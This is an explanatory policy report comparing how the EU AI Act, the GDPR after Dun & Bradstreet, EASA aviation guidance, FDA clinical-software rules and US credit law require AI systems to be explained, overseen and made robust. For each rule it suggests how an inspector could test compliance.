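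In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk itself. They argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments on explanations lend some support to their concern, since participants presumably knew that AI could be wrong and still accepted many of its errors. A hospital could meet an awareness requirement with a training slide, but it would have to test its oversight with planted errors to find out whether it works.

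The provider can build an override button into the system, but the hospital writes the protocol for using it. Article 26 of the Act separately requires deployers, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A protocol like the one in Henderson would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Like the two independent readers in the Swedish breast screening trial, the two people can catch some errors even if neither understands the model.

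Article 15, as the Commission reproduces it, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph deals with errors and faults, and the next with outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour. The attacks it names include poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted changes in a model's output. For a sepsis alert, a mistyped blood pressure reading would come under the first paragraph and a forged one under the second.

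Transparency and protection are therefore separate duties for the same systems, and a provider cannot make up for failing one by meeting the other. They overlap in the instructions, which must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. They can also conflict, since explanations can reveal the confidential information that Article 15 protects, and the Act leaves the provider to balance them.

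Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added this ban when it amended the Act in July. It also covers providers who never intended such use, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and they lack adequate safeguards. Inspectors can judge those safeguards without an explanation of how the model works.

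### When the duties start and how anyone would check them

Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. The same amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

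Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a type of system was lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. According to the regulation's preamble, the provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. A private hospital could therefore buy an opaque sepsis alert in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and none of these three articles would apply to it, although medical device law still would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

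The Act's requirements for medical software are also unsettled. The Commission may limit how Articles 13 to 15, among others, apply to products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties are affected.

Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" give an inspector little to measure. The EU expects technical standards to supply more measurable criteria, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have complied. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, begins with yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. That is a reasonable start, but a provider could tick both boxes for a model that performed as badly as Epic's did in Michigan.

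Article 15 would be the easiest of the three to test properly, because an inspector could repeat the accuracy tests and try to attack the system. For Article 13, an inspector could give nurses the instructions and ask them what an alert means, how often it is right, and for which patients it is unreliable, but the Act requires neither of these checks.

The amending regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they have to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

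### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The explanation was incomplete, and the score seemed to contradict the decision.

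An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a full year, so that CK could check the agency's explanation.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency has to explain them concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court ruled that complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining, but it did not require the agency to disclose its full algorithm.

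The words "actually applied" exclude what ISO/IEC call a justification, which need not have affected the decision. In effect, the Court asked for a faithful explanation that an ordinary customer could understand.

The judges also suggested a way to provide an explanation. They wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might rerun its model and tell her that she would have passed with debts of €3,000 instead of €5,000.

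A list of SHAP scores would probably not be enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that such scores reveal little about the effect of changing an input. A language model's fluent account of the refusal would be worse if it left out what had influenced the result. The judgment does not rule out any technique by name, so a court would have to assess what the customer could learn from a particular explanation.

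An accurate statement of how different data would have changed the decision can still mislead by omission. Any of several changes might have reversed it, and a lender could mention income but leave out postcode. CK could not discover the omission herself because she can't rerun the model.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which can check the explanation and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk.

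The right to an explanation is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence and reaches her own view, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under this provision.

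### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the Commission's text, fills part of that gap. It lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

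Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, so it is close to Buijsman's proposal to allow opaque models where people can still explain the outcome. A bank employee could say that a low score prompted a closer look and that unexplained gaps in the applicant's accounts led to the refusal. But if the score alone led to the refusal, it would be hard to explain the main elements of the decision without explaining the score.

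Article 86 gives loan applicants more of a right to an explanation than it gives most patients. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. A sepsis alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device is not covered unless it also counts as software for emergency patient triage, which Annex III lists. This roughly matches the moral arguments for such a right, which are stronger for credit than for emergency treatment.

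It is not entirely clear when people can start using the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the 2026 regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right. It could also argue that the exemption for older systems covers Article 86, because the exemption refers to the Act as a whole. If a court accepted the second argument, customers of a bank that never significantly changed its scoring model might not gain the right even after 2027.

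Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, concludes that it will not apply where a person can get the explanation under the GDPR. BEUC still thinks the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both it and the GDPR give people an explanation so that they can exercise other rights.

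BEUC concludes from this that an explanation should help people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. A feature attribution could not do that, since it would not show whether anyone had reviewed the result. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and its reading goes further than the wording requires. It has asked for official guidelines that would encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one.

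### Explanations as a safety objective in aviation

Aviation is the clearest case of regulators treating explanations as a safety measure. The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. The EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. The 2026 regulation added this obligation to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law.

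The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, classifies AI by how much authority people keep. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software works with a person as a team, and Level 3 software acts largely by itself. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 set objectives for the first two levels. The agency proposed formal specifications and guidance in November 2025 and published another concept paper in June 2026.

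The 2024 paper distinguishes the people who build and examine a system from those who use it. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how a model behaves, both during development and after an incident. A company seeking approval has to identify these people, state what each of them needs to know, and choose methods that provide that information. The system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, much as COMPOSER does, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

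Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use while working. These must be clear, valid, relevant to the task and suitably detailed. The company must also decide when an explanation should appear, based on the urgency of the situation. If software advises a pilot to divert to another airport an hour before landing, the pilot may want to see the weather and fuel figures behind the advice. Thirty seconds before touchdown, the pilot may only need to know that the landing guidance has become unreliable.

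The objectives become more demanding as the software's role grows. If the software only improves what a pilot can see, existing rules for cockpit displays cover most of what is needed. If it recommends actions, the company has to work out what explanations the pilot needs. The amount of evidence required also depends on how serious a failure would be. This is an advantage over a uniform explainability requirement, which would demand as much of a minor aid as of a system that could cause a crash.

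A simulator is a good way to test such objectives. The company can make a sensor fail and see whether pilots notice, understand what has happened and respond in time. This measures whether the explanation improves what people do, as the trials with clinicians did for heatmaps. The main weakness is that the company proposes what each user needs to know. MCAS showed that a company can get this badly wrong, so much depends on whether the regulator challenges the company's proposal.

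EASA's paper has separate objectives for information security, so explaining a system well does not excuse a company from protecting it. The same is true under the AI Act.

### When American clinical software can avoid review

In the United States, the ability to explain medical software can determine whether its maker needs permission to sell it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The software has to meet four conditions:

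- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patients' records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

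To help clinicians review software's recommendations independently, the FDA advised in 2022 guidance, revised in January 2026, that they be told in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in testing. It also recommended pointing out anything unusual about the individual case, such as missing data. Clinicians would then have information about the system as a whole and some information about the particular recommendation, but independent review does not necessarily require them to follow the model's computation.

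Urgency also affects whether the exemption applies. The 2022 guidance treated software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, partly because people making urgent decisions are more likely to rely on the software than to review its reasons. The exemption better suits software that suggests drugs to a doctor who has time to check a guideline.

The law does not require software to be explainable, because a company can still sell opaque software if the FDA is satisfied that it is safe and effective. The law in effect lets a clinician's review replace the regulator's. The experiments on explanations give reason to doubt that this is an adequate substitute, since seeing the reasons for advice often did not help people spot its errors. A stricter rule would require evidence that clinicians notice when they are shown a wrong recommendation.

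The exemption also shows how a law can treat explainability and security separately. Software that qualifies because clinicians can review its advice also avoids the FDA's cybersecurity requirements for devices, even though a clear explanation doesn't protect against a tampered record.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. These reasons help applicants correct mistakes or improve later applications, and having to give them discourages lenders from discriminating. The requirement applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's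 result.

A lender may not simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant would not see their relevance. The rule thus requires faithful reasons, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does. But the official commentary lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. An applicant in CK's position could therefore learn less about what to change than under the European judgment.

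The commentary accepts several methods for choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The table applies these two methods to an invented applicant.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
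|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 40 | **20** |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 22 | **12** | 24 | 14 |

Existing debt is the main reason by one method, and income by the other. Both answers are valid, but they could lead the applicant to make different plans. SHAP has the same problem, since its scores depend on the choice of reference patient. An inspector can at least repeat the calculation in a simple points system, but if the model is opaque, the lender first needs a post hoc method to divide the score among the factors, and the inspector has to test that method too.

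### The duties compared

The last column of the table gives tests that an inspector could use. The laws themselves require few of them.

| Rule | Who must understand what | Main purpose | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers: what an output means, how accurate the system is and where it fails | Safety and rights, through proper use | Give staff the instructions and ask them to interpret sample outputs. |
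| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers: the system's limits, its outputs and when to override it | Safety and rights | Plant errors and count how many overseers catch. |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nobody needs an explanation, though deployers must receive accuracy figures | Safety, including protection from attack | Repeat the accuracy tests and attempt attacks. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected: the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Individual rights | Compare the explanation with the records of the decision. |
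| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | People affected: how an automated process actually used their data | Individual rights | Rerun the model with altered data and compare the result with the explanation. |
| EASA's objectives | Engineers and investigators: how the model behaves. Pilots and controllers: what they need for the task, in time to use it | Safety | Simulate failures and observe how crews respond. |
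| US exemption for clinical software | Clinicians: the basis of each recommendation | Safety, in place of FDA review | Show clinicians some wrong recommendations and see whether they reject them. |
| US credit rules | Applicants: the specific principal reasons for a refusal | Individual rights and preventing discrimination | Recalculate the reasons from the lender's model and records. |
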